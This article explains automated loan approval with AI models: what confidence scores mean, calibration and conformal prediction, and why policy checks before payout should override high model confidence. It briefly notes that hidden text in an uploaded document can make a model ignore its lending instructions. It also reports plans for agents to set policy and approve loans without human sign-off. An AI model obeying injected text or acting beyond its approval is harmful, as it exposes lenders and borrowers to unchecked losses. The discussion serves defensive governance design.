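# Automated loan approval with an AI model: confidence scores, policy checks and what governance can guarantee

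## How a model comes to approve a loan, and one disputed case

Automated loan approval means using software to decide, or help decide, whether to grant a loan. The software is usually a statistical model that turns facts about an applicant into a score. Some lenders now also use language models, which learn from text and can read documents and write answers. A few let a model work as an agent, which can take actions through other software as well as give advice.

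A model's output is only a proposal until a further step puts it into effect. Before that step, lenders commonly check a proposed approval against policy rules, which are written lending conditions that software can test, such as a minimum credit score. This policy check is part of a wider governance layer, which is everything around the model that limits its decisions, records them and establishes who is accountable for them. The layer also includes human review, a log of decisions, monitoring, and control over who may change the rules. It matters most when the model's output conflicts with the rules, as when the model gives an approval a very high confidence score but the applicant's income, debts and payment history look poor.

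### From application to payout

A loan applicant states an income and the amount they want to borrow, and usually supplies payslips or bank statements. The lender then has to confirm that this information is genuine. In a company filing, Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, says its platform takes applications, verifies the information in them, and underwrites the loans, which means assessing their risk. A mistake in verification affects every later step because they all use the same figures.

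The credit file, a credit bureau's record of past borrowing, comes next. American bureaus condense it into a score from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, explains in its examiner handbook *Installment Lending* (2016) that the score reflects how the person has repaid in the past, how much debt they carry, how long they have used credit, how much new credit they have sought and of what types. Income is not on that list, so lenders look separately at the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.

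In a conventional system, the model combines such inputs into a probability of default, or into an output that can be converted into one. This probability is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed within a stated period. The OCC notes that developers usually count an account as bad once it is 60 or 90 days past due, and that predictions cover the next six months to two years. Many loans run longer than two years, so even an accurate prediction may cover only the first part of the loan.

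A cut-off turns the model's output into a decision. The model ranks applicants, and the lender sets the cut-off based on how many bad loans it can tolerate. In an OCC example, a bank can tolerate a delinquency rate of roughly 6%. Borrowers who score 200 or more on the bank's own scale fall behind at an average rate of 5.7%, so a cut-off of 200 suits the bank. Admitting the next band down, where 9.4% fall behind, would push the average above 6.6%. Most large retail lenders use two cut-offs. They approve high scores, reject low ones and send borderline cases to an underwriter. Sending a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically is called a referral.

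Policy rules apply alongside the score. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) lists four possible results of an automated process: automatic approval, automatic decline, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to decline. The recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Most unsecured loans, which are not backed by property or another asset, are approved or declined automatically because the criteria are mainly past credit performance, with some standards for income and loan amount. The OCC therefore calls the criteria at each decision point "extremely important" and wants them to follow the bank's written guidelines.

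People can still depart from the model's recommendation or from a policy rule, which is called an override. The OCC warns that loans approved below a bank's cut-off often perform worse than loans above it, and it expects banks to track the number of overrides, the reasons for them and their results. In its view, a large number of policy exceptions may mean that a bank is taking more risk than it wants, or that the policy is too strict and turns away good business.

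If the approval stands, the lender issues a contract, the borrower accepts it and the lender pays out. Banks have traditionally had different staff handle approvals and payouts. Those who pay out the money typically work independently of the lending department and do not report to its managers. The OCC says that banks have suffered losses that this separation would have prevented.

### Scorecards, language models and agents

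The word "model" covers systems that differ in what they have learned from and what they can do. A scorecard is a formula that a developer fits to past loans with known outcomes. It gives weight to whatever distinguished borrowers who repaid from those who did not. A lender with enough loan history can build a custom scorecard, and other lenders can buy a generic one based on the pooled records of many lenders. Newer machine-learning models do the same job with more inputs and more complicated formulas. Both kinds of model learn from repayment records, and their output is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay.

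A language model can read the payslips, the bank statements and the applicant's own explanation, summarise them and recommend a decision, but its general training was on text and may not have taught it which loans went bad. The Paypers' *Liberis launches Ada, an AI underwriting agent* describes a system built partly on such models. Liberis, which finances businesses, had already automated 85% of its financing decisions. Ada handles the more complex remainder, where underwriting took up about 48% of the time spent processing an application. It gathers bank, company-register and credit-bureau data and gives the underwriter a summary of risks, a suggested action and a confidence score, which is a number from 0 to 1 that a model attaches to its own output. The underwriter makes the final decision, and Liberis records the exchange to improve the system.

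An AI agent can also carry out the loan decision. In Arabian Business' *‘Agentic AI’ takes over credit sanctions role*, Siobhan Byron, an executive at the software company Finastra, described the personal loans of Liv, the digital bank of Emirates NBD in Dubai, which go up to 200,000 dirhams (about $54,000). According to Byron, an agent takes in bureau scores, salary payments and behavioural data, approves or declines the loan, books it in the bank's central system and sends the money to the customer, all in under three seconds and with no human involvement. This description comes from a software seller, not the bank. If it is accurate, approval and payout are now a single operation, and any control has to be built into it because no one has time to intervene.

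Product names don't reliably indicate these differences. Liberis calls Ada an agent, but it only makes recommendations. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) distinguishes predictive, generative and agentic tools in nearly the same way, and notes that one vendor's platform may contain all three. Control depends on whether the system can change anything without approval from a person or another piece of software.

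### The disputed case

In an invented example, a person applies for an unsecured loan of $20,000 to fund new spending rather than pay off existing debts. The model recommends approval.

| | Applicant | Lender's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 540 | at least 600 |
| Monthly income | $3,000 | no separate rule |
| Monthly debt payments | $1,740 | no separate rule |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 58% | at most 45% |
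| Missed payments, past year | 2 | no separate rule |
| Model's output | approve, confidence 0.97 | |

The application fails both of the lender's rules by a wide margin. The score is 60 points below the minimum. At a ratio of 45%, an income of $3,000 supports debt payments of $1,350 a month, and the applicant already pays $390 more than that.

Other lenders might set different limits, but most would consider this applicant risky. The OCC gives an illustrative list of features common among subprime borrowers, who have a markedly higher risk of default than a bank's usual customers. The list includes a credit score of 660 or below, a debt-to-income ratio of 50% or more, and two or more payments at least 30 days late within a year. The applicant has the first two features, and would have the third if both missed payments were at least 30 days late.

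None of this proves that the applicant will default. A credit score and a ratio are coarse measures, and a model with a year of bank statements may have detected a recent pay rise or a debt that ends next month. Or it may have misread a payslip. The output looks the same in both cases, and the 0.97 could be the probability of different things, depending on the kind of system that produced it. The dispute is therefore about what the lender should do while it does not know whether the model is right.

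### What a wrong approval costs

The lender can lose much more on a loan than it can earn. A loan that goes well earns the interest, less the cost of funds and administration. If the borrower defaults early, the lender can lose most of the $20,000, because it has no collateral to sell and can only pursue a borrower who has little to spare.

The borrower has $1,260 a month left after existing debt payments. Spread over five years, the new loan would take another $333 a month even without interest. That would raise the debt-to-income ratio to 69% and leave $927 a month for all other expenses. Interest makes both figures worse. If the borrower then misses payments, they will appear on the credit file and make the next loan more expensive or harder to get.

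Before the contract is signed, a lender can correct a mistaken recommendation to approve by not making the loan. Afterwards the lender is bound by the contract, and once the borrower has spent the money, the lender may be unable to recover it. A mistaken refusal also does harm, since the applicant may go without something important or turn to a more expensive lender, but the first lender can still reconsider and approve. The main argument for checking policy before the payout, rather than in a later audit, is that a mistaken approval is harder to reverse.

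A faulty model or a badly placed cut-off repeats its error on every similar application until someone notices, whereas a loan officer who misjudges one file makes one bad loan. The OCC says of installment lending in general that, in a highly automated operation, "seemingly small decisions can quickly create big problems" if no one monitors them well.

### How far practice has gone in 2026

American consumer lenders already routinely approve loans without a human reading the application. Upstart (2026) reported 574,089 loans worth $4.1 billion for the third quarter of the year, or more than 6,000 loans a day at an average of about $7,000. The company says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". This percentage does not cover applications that were refused. The rating agency KBRA describes banks using Upstart's application flow, credit model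 and verification to make loans according to their own underwriting standards, so the model's proposal and the lending policy come from separate organisations.

Business lending has changed less visibly. According to Legal 500, software may score a company, rate its risk and compare it with its peers before the banker picks up the phone, and other tools then help draft the memorandum the credit committee relies on. Banks often haven't formally added these tools to their credit policy or list of models. In the article's hypothetical example, a bank buys a tool to copy figures out of financial statements. The tool begins to flag loan conditions that the borrower might breach, then drafts parts of the memorandum, and eventually the risk ratings change with its output. The article is a lawyer's account and doesn't count how many banks fit this pattern, but it does show that a model can gain influence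 over approvals without anyone deciding to give it that influence.

Some lenders plan to remove the remaining human approval. EnterpriseAM's *What does AI mean for your job?* (2026), the transcript of a panel held in Egypt, quotes Nils Bachtler, chief executive of the credit company Klivvr, as saying that the company's agents now create lending policies and collection strategies that no one on the staff had thought of. A person still approves the result in underwriting and other critical areas, but Bachtler expected that agents would very soon "deploy that on their own". A later EnterpriseAM article reported this as an expectation that agents will make underwriting decisions without any human approval, though his words fit new policies and strategies at least as well as individual loans. That reading is hardly more reassuring, because a policy check gives little protection if the system it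 is meant to restrict can also rewrite the policy. According to EnterpriseAM's edited account of the panel, Klivvr is testing agents against its own teams before giving them more autonomy.

Automated approval appeals to lenders because reviewing a small loan by hand can cost most of what the loan earns. Ahmed Abaza, who runs the Egyptian software firm Synapse Analytics, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times as many customers as before, with 40% fewer bad loans. These are a vendor's figures, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from a change in the economy or in who applied. Todd Wilcox, chief executive of HSBC Egypt, said at the outlet's forum that AI with poor governance and no accountability "simply leads to making bad decisions faster".

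Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, made a better argument for trusting a model over older criteria in *Winning in the AI Era*, a speech to bankers in August (Malhotra, 2026). He said traditional underwriting depends on financial history, which is thin or missing for first-time borrowers, gig workers and small firms without formal accounts. Models that learn from cash flows, tax filings and utility payments can, he said, reach many of these people at a fraction of the cost per loan. He also ruled out "The model decided" as an answer to a customer, an auditor or the central bank.

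Malhotra's argument applies only partly to the applicant with the score of 540. It is strongest for people whose credit files contain almost nothing, because a rule that demands a good score rejects them for lack of evidence. The disputed applicant's file, however, contains missed payments and heavy debts. Other data might still outweigh that record, but no one can tell from a bare recommendation to approve whether the model found strong enough evidence.

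## What a confidence score says about a single loan

Developers use "confidence" for at least five quantities, and only one concerns repayment. If the disputed applicant's 0.97 is the probability of repayment, the lender can use it with the cost of a default to work out whether the loan is worth making.

### Five quantities called confidence

Subtracting a scorecard's probability of default from one gives the probability of repayment, so a score of 0.97 from such a model means a 3% chance of default. The lender can check this later by counting what share of the loans with that score defaulted.

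Other models learn from past decisions instead of past repayments. Each training example pairs an application with the underwriter's decision, and the model outputs the probability of the label "approve". A score of 0.97 then means that underwriters approved about 97 in 100 similar applications. If they approved loans too readily, the model does too, and a later default does not count as an error because "approve" was the correct label.

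A language model produces its answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If a recommendation has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the product is 0.94. Because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, some developers use the geometric mean instead, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. In this example, the geometric mean is 0.98. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit scoring, warns that these numbers are "not probabilities of an economic event" and that a lender would have to calibrate them against actual defaults before treating them as such.

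A developer can also ask the language model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call this verbalized confidence. They point out that a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its written numbers are not, or the reverse. Users and other software normally receive the written number, because the token probabilities stay inside the system.

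Another kind of confidence score measures agreement across repeated runs. The developer submits the same application n times and divides the count of the most frequent answer by n, so 97 approvals in 100 runs give 0.97. This measures how stable the answer is, so a model that misreads a payslip the same way every time will still score 1.0. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that every run agreed on four of one model's nine wrong answers to trivia questions.

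Lenders can set a cut-off for referral on any of these numbers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) explains that moving the cut-off trades the share of cases that software handles against the error rate among them. But what counts as an error depends on which decisions the developers mark as correct. If they mark an approval as correct whenever it matches an underwriter's past decision, a flawless score will predict underwriters' decisions but may still be a poor predictor of whether borrowers repay.

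### Calibration and how to measure it

The theory is easiest to follow in the most favourable case, where 0.97 really is an estimated probability of repayment. Let Y be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not, and let q be the model's score. The score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | q = p) = p

for every value p that the model produces. Of the loans with a score of 0.97, in other words, 97% are repaid. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this is a property of a population. A model that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right.

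A single loan cannot confirm or refute its own score, because it has only one outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating worlds in which a fixed rule determines the outcome from several factors. A written memo discloses only some of those factors, and the researchers can calculate the exact probability of an outcome given only the memo. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who bring in 80.7% of its revenue. Its probability of default within a year is exactly 12.3%. Real lenders cannot calculate an exact probability this way, so they have to group loans with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that repaid.

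Expected calibration error summarises that comparison. It takes the gap between average score and actual frequency in each group, or bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the loans. Ten invented loans are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Stated probability of repayment | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

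Each bin holds half the loans, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.05. On average, the stated probabilities are five percentage points off.

The Brier score is the average of (q − Y)², the squared difference between each loan's confidence score q and its outcome Y. Lower is better. A repaid loan with a score of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the total, and a default at the same score adds 0.81. At a score of 0.60, repayment adds 0.16 and default adds 0.36. The ten loans add up to 2.05, which gives a Brier score of 0.205.

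The two measures can rank models differently. Seven of the ten borrowers repaid, so a model that gave every applicant 0.70 would reduce the expected calibration error from 0.05 to zero, even though its scores would not distinguish one applicant from another. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that measures based on bins can reward this kind of collapse. The Brier score, by contrast, would get slightly worse, rising from 0.205 to 0.210.

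A standard decomposition, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in a few lines, explains the difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the bins' repayment rates spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, so it is the same for every model tested on the same loans. For the ten loans, the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The lazy model has a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its total is 0.210.

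Both measures need far more than ten loans. *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, another chapter of the credit-scoring textbook, notes that a bin of 20 loans has a standard error of about 0.10, so a perfectly calibrated model can appear to be off by 20 percentage points. It adds that bins this small tend to lie at the extremes of the score range, where mistakes cost the most.

### How a calibrated score can hide a bad subgroup

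Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans that the model approved with a confidence score of exactly 0.97. Thirty borrowers default, which matches the score. The lender then separates the 40 borrowers who had poor metrics like the disputed applicant's from the other 960.

| Borrowers | Loans | Stated default rate | Defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor metrics | 40 | 3% | 10 | 25% |
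| All others | 960 | 3% | 20 | 2.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 3% |

The expected calibration error is zero even though the stated risk for the 40 loans is less than an eighth of their actual risk, because the other 960 are slightly less risky than stated. The Brier score reveals little more. It is 0.0291 for these loans and would fall only to 0.0271 if the model gave each of the two groups its correct probability.

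Recalibration, the usual fix for a badly calibrated score, does not help either. It fits a curve that maps each raw score to a corrected one, for example 0.97 to 0.95 if 5% of loans scored 0.97 went bad. Because both groups have the same raw score, they also get the same corrected score. To separate them, the lender needs information from outside the score, and its own policy rules contain some.

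Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group and every score, the average true probability among members with that score must be within a small tolerance α of the score. In the example, the gap for borrowers with poor metrics is 0.97 − 0.75 = 0.22. The paper was motivated by the opposite error, in which a model gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability and the lender turns away those who would have repaid.

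Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated without making it less accurate, although doing so requires more data. The groups must be large enough, and a simple computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, must be able to identify them. "Credit score below 600 and debt-to-income ratio above 45%" easily qualifies. Covering every conceivable group is impossible with limited data, because it would amount to predicting each person perfectly.

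An auditor who searches thousands of groups after the outcomes are in will find some that did badly by chance. For much the same reason, Dai and colleagues showed, measured multicalibration error tends to be above zero even when the predictions are the true probabilities. The 40 borrowers are a fairer test, provided the lender wrote its rules before it saw the defaults. Ten defaults among 40 give a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the group's true default rate plausibly lies between 12% and 38%. This range excludes 3%, but how far the true rate is above 3% remains quite uncertain.

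### The break-even probability of default

Whether a 25% risk is too high depends on the money at stake. Let m be the lender's margin on a loan that goes well, after funding and administration, and L its loss on a default, both as shares of the amount lent. With a probability of default p, the expected profit per dollar is

(1 − p) × m − p × L

This is positive when p × (m + L) is less than m, so the lender should approve only if

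p < m / (m + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, and advises measuring every result from the same baseline. Here the baseline is the lender's position before it decides, so a refusal is worth zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

With an illustrative margin of 8% and a loss of 60%, the break-even probability of default is 0.08 / 0.68, or 11.8%. On the disputed $20,000 loan, repayment earns $1,600 and default costs $12,000. At a 3% probability of default, the loan has an expected profit of $1,192. At 25%, it has an expected loss of $1,800, even though the borrower has a 75% chance of repaying. In Elkan's example of the same logic, a bank may rationally block a large credit card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. The healthcare company in the simulated memo,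 at 12.3%, is just above the break-even and would also be declined.

A lender could try to cover the risk by charging more interest. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) sets the minimum interest, after funding costs, at the expected loss, which is the amount lent times the share lost in a default times the probability of default. If the disputed loan has a 25% probability of default, its expected loss is $3,000, nearly twice the $1,600 margin. Higher interest would also make default more likely, because it would raise the monthly payments of a borrower who already spends 58% of their income on debt.

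The formula works only if the score is a probability of repayment. A break-even default rate of 11.8% is the same as a repayment rate of 88.2%, and a 0.97 probability of repayment is well above that. If the 0.97 is a token probability or a rate of agreement between runs, comparing it with 88.2% is meaningless. *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* makes the same point about scores that rank borrowers well but are poorly calibrated.

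The same calculation gives the value of a rule that refuses everyone with poor metrics. If 10 of the 40 would default, refusing them all saves the lender $72,000. If only 2 would default, the loans would have earned $60,800 and lost $24,000, so the rule costs the lender $36,800. The rule saves money only if more than 11.8% of the people who fail it but still get a high score would default, which here means at least five of the 40. How bad their metrics look does not settle whether that is true. The plausible range of 12% to 38% supports the rule in this example, but only just at its lower end.

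Referral could in principle earn the lender more than a flat refusal. If a reviewer could pick out the 30 good borrowers without error, the lender would earn $48,000 on them, or $1,200 for each of the 40 files reviewed. Real reviewers make mistakes, so $1,200 is the upper limit on what a review could be worth to this lender. These sums leave out the costs to the borrower.

### What a clash between confidence and metrics may mean

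If the model already accounts for the credit score, debts and missed payments, and its scores are calibrated among applicants who fail the rules, the rules add no information. A score of 0.97 would already reflect the factors that made the applicant fail. A conflict between a high score and a failed rule is informative when one of those conditions may not hold. Such a conflict can arise in several ways that call for different responses.

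The model may have useful information that the rules don't take into account. Suppose $600 of the applicant's $1,740 in monthly debt payments goes toward a car loan that ends next month. The debt-to-income ratio will then fall from 58% to 38%, below the 45% limit. The credit score would still be too low, but the case for the loan is clearly stronger than it appears under the rules.

A data error can cause the same conflict between the score and the policy check. If software reads a monthly income of $3,000 as $30,000, the ratio comes out at 5.8% and the model gives a high score. The conflict appears only because the policy check used a different source for income. If both had used the misread payslip, they would have agreed and the error would have gone undetected.

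The applicant may also be unlike anyone in the training data. A fitted formula produces a score for any input, even a combination of traits with hardly any records, and the score need not move towards 0.5 when records are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty built into the situation. A lender that knows a group defaults 25% of the time faces the built-in kind and can refuse or reprice the loan, while a lender that doesn't know the group's default rate needs more evidence. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe one warning sign, which is disagreement about the case among several models trained in slightly different ways. Checking for disagreement is only a partial safeguard, since models that share the same gap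 in their data may all extrapolate in the same direction.

Fraud is the remaining possibility. An applicant can forge a payslip or write a persuasive explanation but can't easily alter a credit bureau's records. A forgery would therefore produce excellent documents alongside a poor credit file, but so would a genuine recent pay rise. Calibration offers little protection against forgery because it describes how past applicants with the same score behaved, and a forger designs the application to get that score.

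A lender can tell these explanations apart only by checking the sources, such as by confirming the salary with the employer or asking for the car loan's final statement. Over time, it can also record how earlier clashes turned out, although lending data are incomplete on those outcomes.

### Selective labels and changing conditions

A lender learns how a loan turns out only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender that publishes a model, uses it to score the people who then apply, and observes repayment only for those whose score clears the cut-off. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome of a case.

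Repayment records can leave the default rate across all applicants very uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications from 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub. LendingClub granted 53,367 of these loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. The default rate across all applicants would have been 2.2% if they had all repaid and 88.6% if they had all defaulted. Neither extreme is believable, but the repayment records alone can't exclude them.

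A calibration test on granted loans covers only people who resemble past successful applicants. Earlier studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending model is for everyone who applies. The problem is acute when the model and a policy check disagree about an applicant. A lender that has always enforced a minimum credit score of 600 has no repayment history for people at 540, so its model's confidence score of 0.97 for such a person is an extrapolation.

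Even if a lender sometimes made exceptions, its records are misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that selective labels are harder to handle when the decision-maker had information that isn't in the data. An underwriter who approved applicants with a score of 540 may have had a good reason, such as a letter from a new employer. Even if those borrowers did well, others with the same numbers and no letter might not.

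Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, using a family of methods called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such analysis, of a German bank that received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. The bank had refused the people it thought most likely to default, so the missing outcomes differ systematically from the observed ones. According to the paper, the data do not determine the quantity that the correction is supposed to correct, so any answer depends on the analyst's assumptions.

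The direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the rules would exclude, preferably chosen at random, and see whether they repay. A lender that never does this cannot find out whether its rule is saving money or turning away good business. These loans can be expensive, though. In the example, the 40 loans to borrowers with poor metrics lost $72,000 and narrowed the estimated default rate only to between 12% and 38%.

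Calibration also goes out of date. *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* gives the example of a mild recession that raises a lender's default rate from 2% to 4%. The model may still rank applicants as well as before, so a lender that monitors only the ranking won't notice that every probability the model gives is now too optimistic.

Elkan derived how to update the estimates when only the overall default rate has changed. The correction multiplies each applicant's odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) by the same factor. If the default rate rises from 2% to 4%, that factor is 2.04. An applicant at 3% moves to 5.9%, and one at 7% moves to 13.3%, which is past the break-even point. A lender that kept using the old estimates would have to lower its cut-off from 11.8% to 6.1% to get the same result. However, recessions rarely affect all borrowers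 equally. People with heavy debts are less able to cope with losing a job, and if their risk rises faster than average, a uniform correction will still underestimate it.

Tests should therefore use loans in date order. The textbook chapter recommends fitting the model on loans from one period, calibrating it on a later period and evaluating it on a period after that. Splitting the loans at random means that later loans are used to correct predictions for earlier ones, which makes the results look better than those the lender will get in practice.

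### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model, which is stronger than a measured track record. It replaces the single score with a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the method for numerical outcomes, and the same logic applies to whether a loan defaults.

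The lender sets aside some finished loans, say 99, that the model was not trained on. For each loan, it measures surprise as one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and, for a 95% guarantee, takes the 95th. If that value is 0.60, the set for a new applicant includes every outcome with a surprise of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.40. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.97 gets the set "repay". An applicant at 0.55 gets "repay or default", which is a natural reason for referral.

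The guarantee requires only that the new loan and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new loan's surprise is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling among the lowest 95. In symbols, where C(X) is the set for an applicant with features X,

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 0.95

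*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores*, also from the textbook, emphasises that the model can be of any kind and the sample of any size. But exchangeability is a demanding condition in lending. Granted loans are not exchangeable with the whole pool of applicants, nor are loans from a boom with applications in a recession. In a medical example, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that prediction sets meant to be right 90% of the time were right less than 30% of the time on patients from a different source.

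Even where the condition holds, the probability is an average over everyone who might apply. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if each of the 1,000 approvals gets the set "repay", the sets are right 97% of the time, which is above the guaranteed rate, but 75% of the time among the 40 borrowers with poor metrics.

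No refinement of the method can turn this into a guarantee for each applicant. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, a method with 95% coverage at every individual set of features must produce intervals of infinite expected length almost everywhere. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same features, so without assumptions, people with exactly this applicant's features could behave differently from everyone with similar features. For loans, the equivalent of an infinite interval is an uninformative set that nearly always contains both outcomes.

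Guaranteeing coverage for every group above a certain size is almost as hard. A crude method is to require much higher coverage overall. To guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 4% of the loans, the lender would need 99.8% coverage overall. Errors would then affect only 0.2% of all loans, which is at most 5% of any such group even if they all fell within it. In the example, "repay" is right for only 97% of the approvals, so the lender would have to use the set with both outcomes. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that must cover all possible groups can do essentially better than this crude one.

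*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures for obtaining guarantees for a few large groups named in advance. A lender could treat applicants who fail its policy as one such group and calibrate on them alone. For 95% coverage, it would need at least 19 finished loans to such applicants, but a lender that has always enforced its policy has made no such loans.

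## What a policy check before payout can guarantee

A policy check before payout can guarantee only that an approved loan met the lender's written rules. Because this guarantee is about the lender's system rather than its borrowers, it needs no repayment history and does not assume that new applicants resemble old ones.

### The model proposes and the rules decide

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule-based software, calls this design "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model suggests an action, and written rules admit it, refuse it with a reason or narrow the choices. The catalogue recommends the design for systems that take actions such as sending money, when people can define the acceptable outcomes but not the best one. Lending fits this description because a lender can set a maximum debt-to-income ratio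 without knowing which applicants below it will be the best borrowers.

A simpler option is to write the policy into the model's instructions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one. A model instructed never to approve a loan with a ratio above 45% may still do so if it miscalculates the ratio, or if text hidden in an uploaded document causes it to ignore the instruction.

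Only part of a lending policy can become rules of this kind. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype for corporate loans at Erste Bank in Austria. The bank's policy has 90 numbered paragraphs, which yielded 36 rules that software could test on a loan file. Many of the other paragraphs define terms, assign responsibilities or govern internal procedures, and some depend on data in other systems. A loan can therefore satisfy all 36 rules and still breach the policy.

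### The check, step by step

1. The model submits a proposal with the applicant's identity, the amount, the term and its confidence score.
2. The check fetches the income, debts and credit score from the system of record, which is the database that the lender treats as authoritative. It ignores any figures in the model's summary.
3. It loads the version of the policy rules that applies to this application.
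4. It tests every rule and keeps each result.
5. It returns "refuse" if the applicant fails any rule that the lender has marked for refusal, "refer" if the only failures are on rules marked for referral, and "approve" if there are no failures. The answer names the failed rules.
6. It writes the proposal, inputs, rule version, results and outcome to a log.
7. The payment system releases the money only when it receives an approval for exactly this loan.

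The second step matters because the model's summary may contain the very mistake that made the model confident.

A policy check needs a separate rule for missing data. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a check for high-risk actions by AI systems that labels each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only valid evidence counts towards approval. Under this scheme, an applicant with no credit score does not meet the minimum score by default, and the log distinguishes a missing score from a low one.

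For the disputed application, the check produces these results:

| Policy rule | Recorded inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score at least 600 | 540 | fail |
| Debt-to-income ratio at most 45% | $1,740 / $3,000 = 58% | fail |

The check does not approve the loan. It refuses or refers it, depending on how the lender marked the two rules when writing them. The 0.97 confidence score is logged so the lender can later study such clashes, but it does not affect the outcome. Handschuh and colleagues apply the same principle to every design in their catalogue. The software stores a model's confidence as a number and accepts a statement only on evidence that the rules can check.

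Some checks stop at the first failure, as does the algorithm in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), a design for authorising the actions of AI agents. That is enough to block a payout, but it would give this applicant only one of the two reasons for the refusal. The applicant might spend a year raising the credit score before learning that the ratio was also too high.

### Why confidence should not switch a rule off

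Suppose the lender waives its rules whenever the model's confidence is 0.95 or more. The disputed loan then goes through, and the rules apply only to proposals with lower scores, which the lender could have sent to a person based on the score alone. The lender needs the rules mainly to catch mistakes that have high confidence scores. A misread or forged payslip can also raise the score, which would exempt the loan from the rule that might have stopped it.

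A short proof by Wu and colleagues clarifies how confidence can be used safely. Let A(R) be the set of proposals that a list of rules R allows. If a proposal must pass every rule on the list, then adding a rule r gives

A(R ∪ {r}) ⊆ A(R)

because anything that passes the longer list also passes the shorter one. A lender can add "confidence at least 0.80" as such a rule, and the change can only remove approvals. A waiver for high confidence is different because it joins the rules with "or", which lets through proposals that fail them.

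Confidence scores should only be used to make a loan decision more cautious. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that applies fixed prohibitions first, then asks for clarification if confidence is low and requires explicit confirmation for high-risk actions. Only confident, low-risk requests go ahead immediately. Likewise, if an applicant passes every rule but the confidence score is 0.55, a lender could refer the application for review. If an applicant fails a rule, the lender could ignore a score of 0.97.

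A lender can change a policy rule, on a stated date and with a named person accountable, if it has evidence that the score is a calibrated probability of repayment among applicants who fail the rule. The best argument for waiving the rule instead is that it adds no information when the score is calibrated in this way. But waivers would make the same change one loan at a time, whether or not the lender had that evidence.

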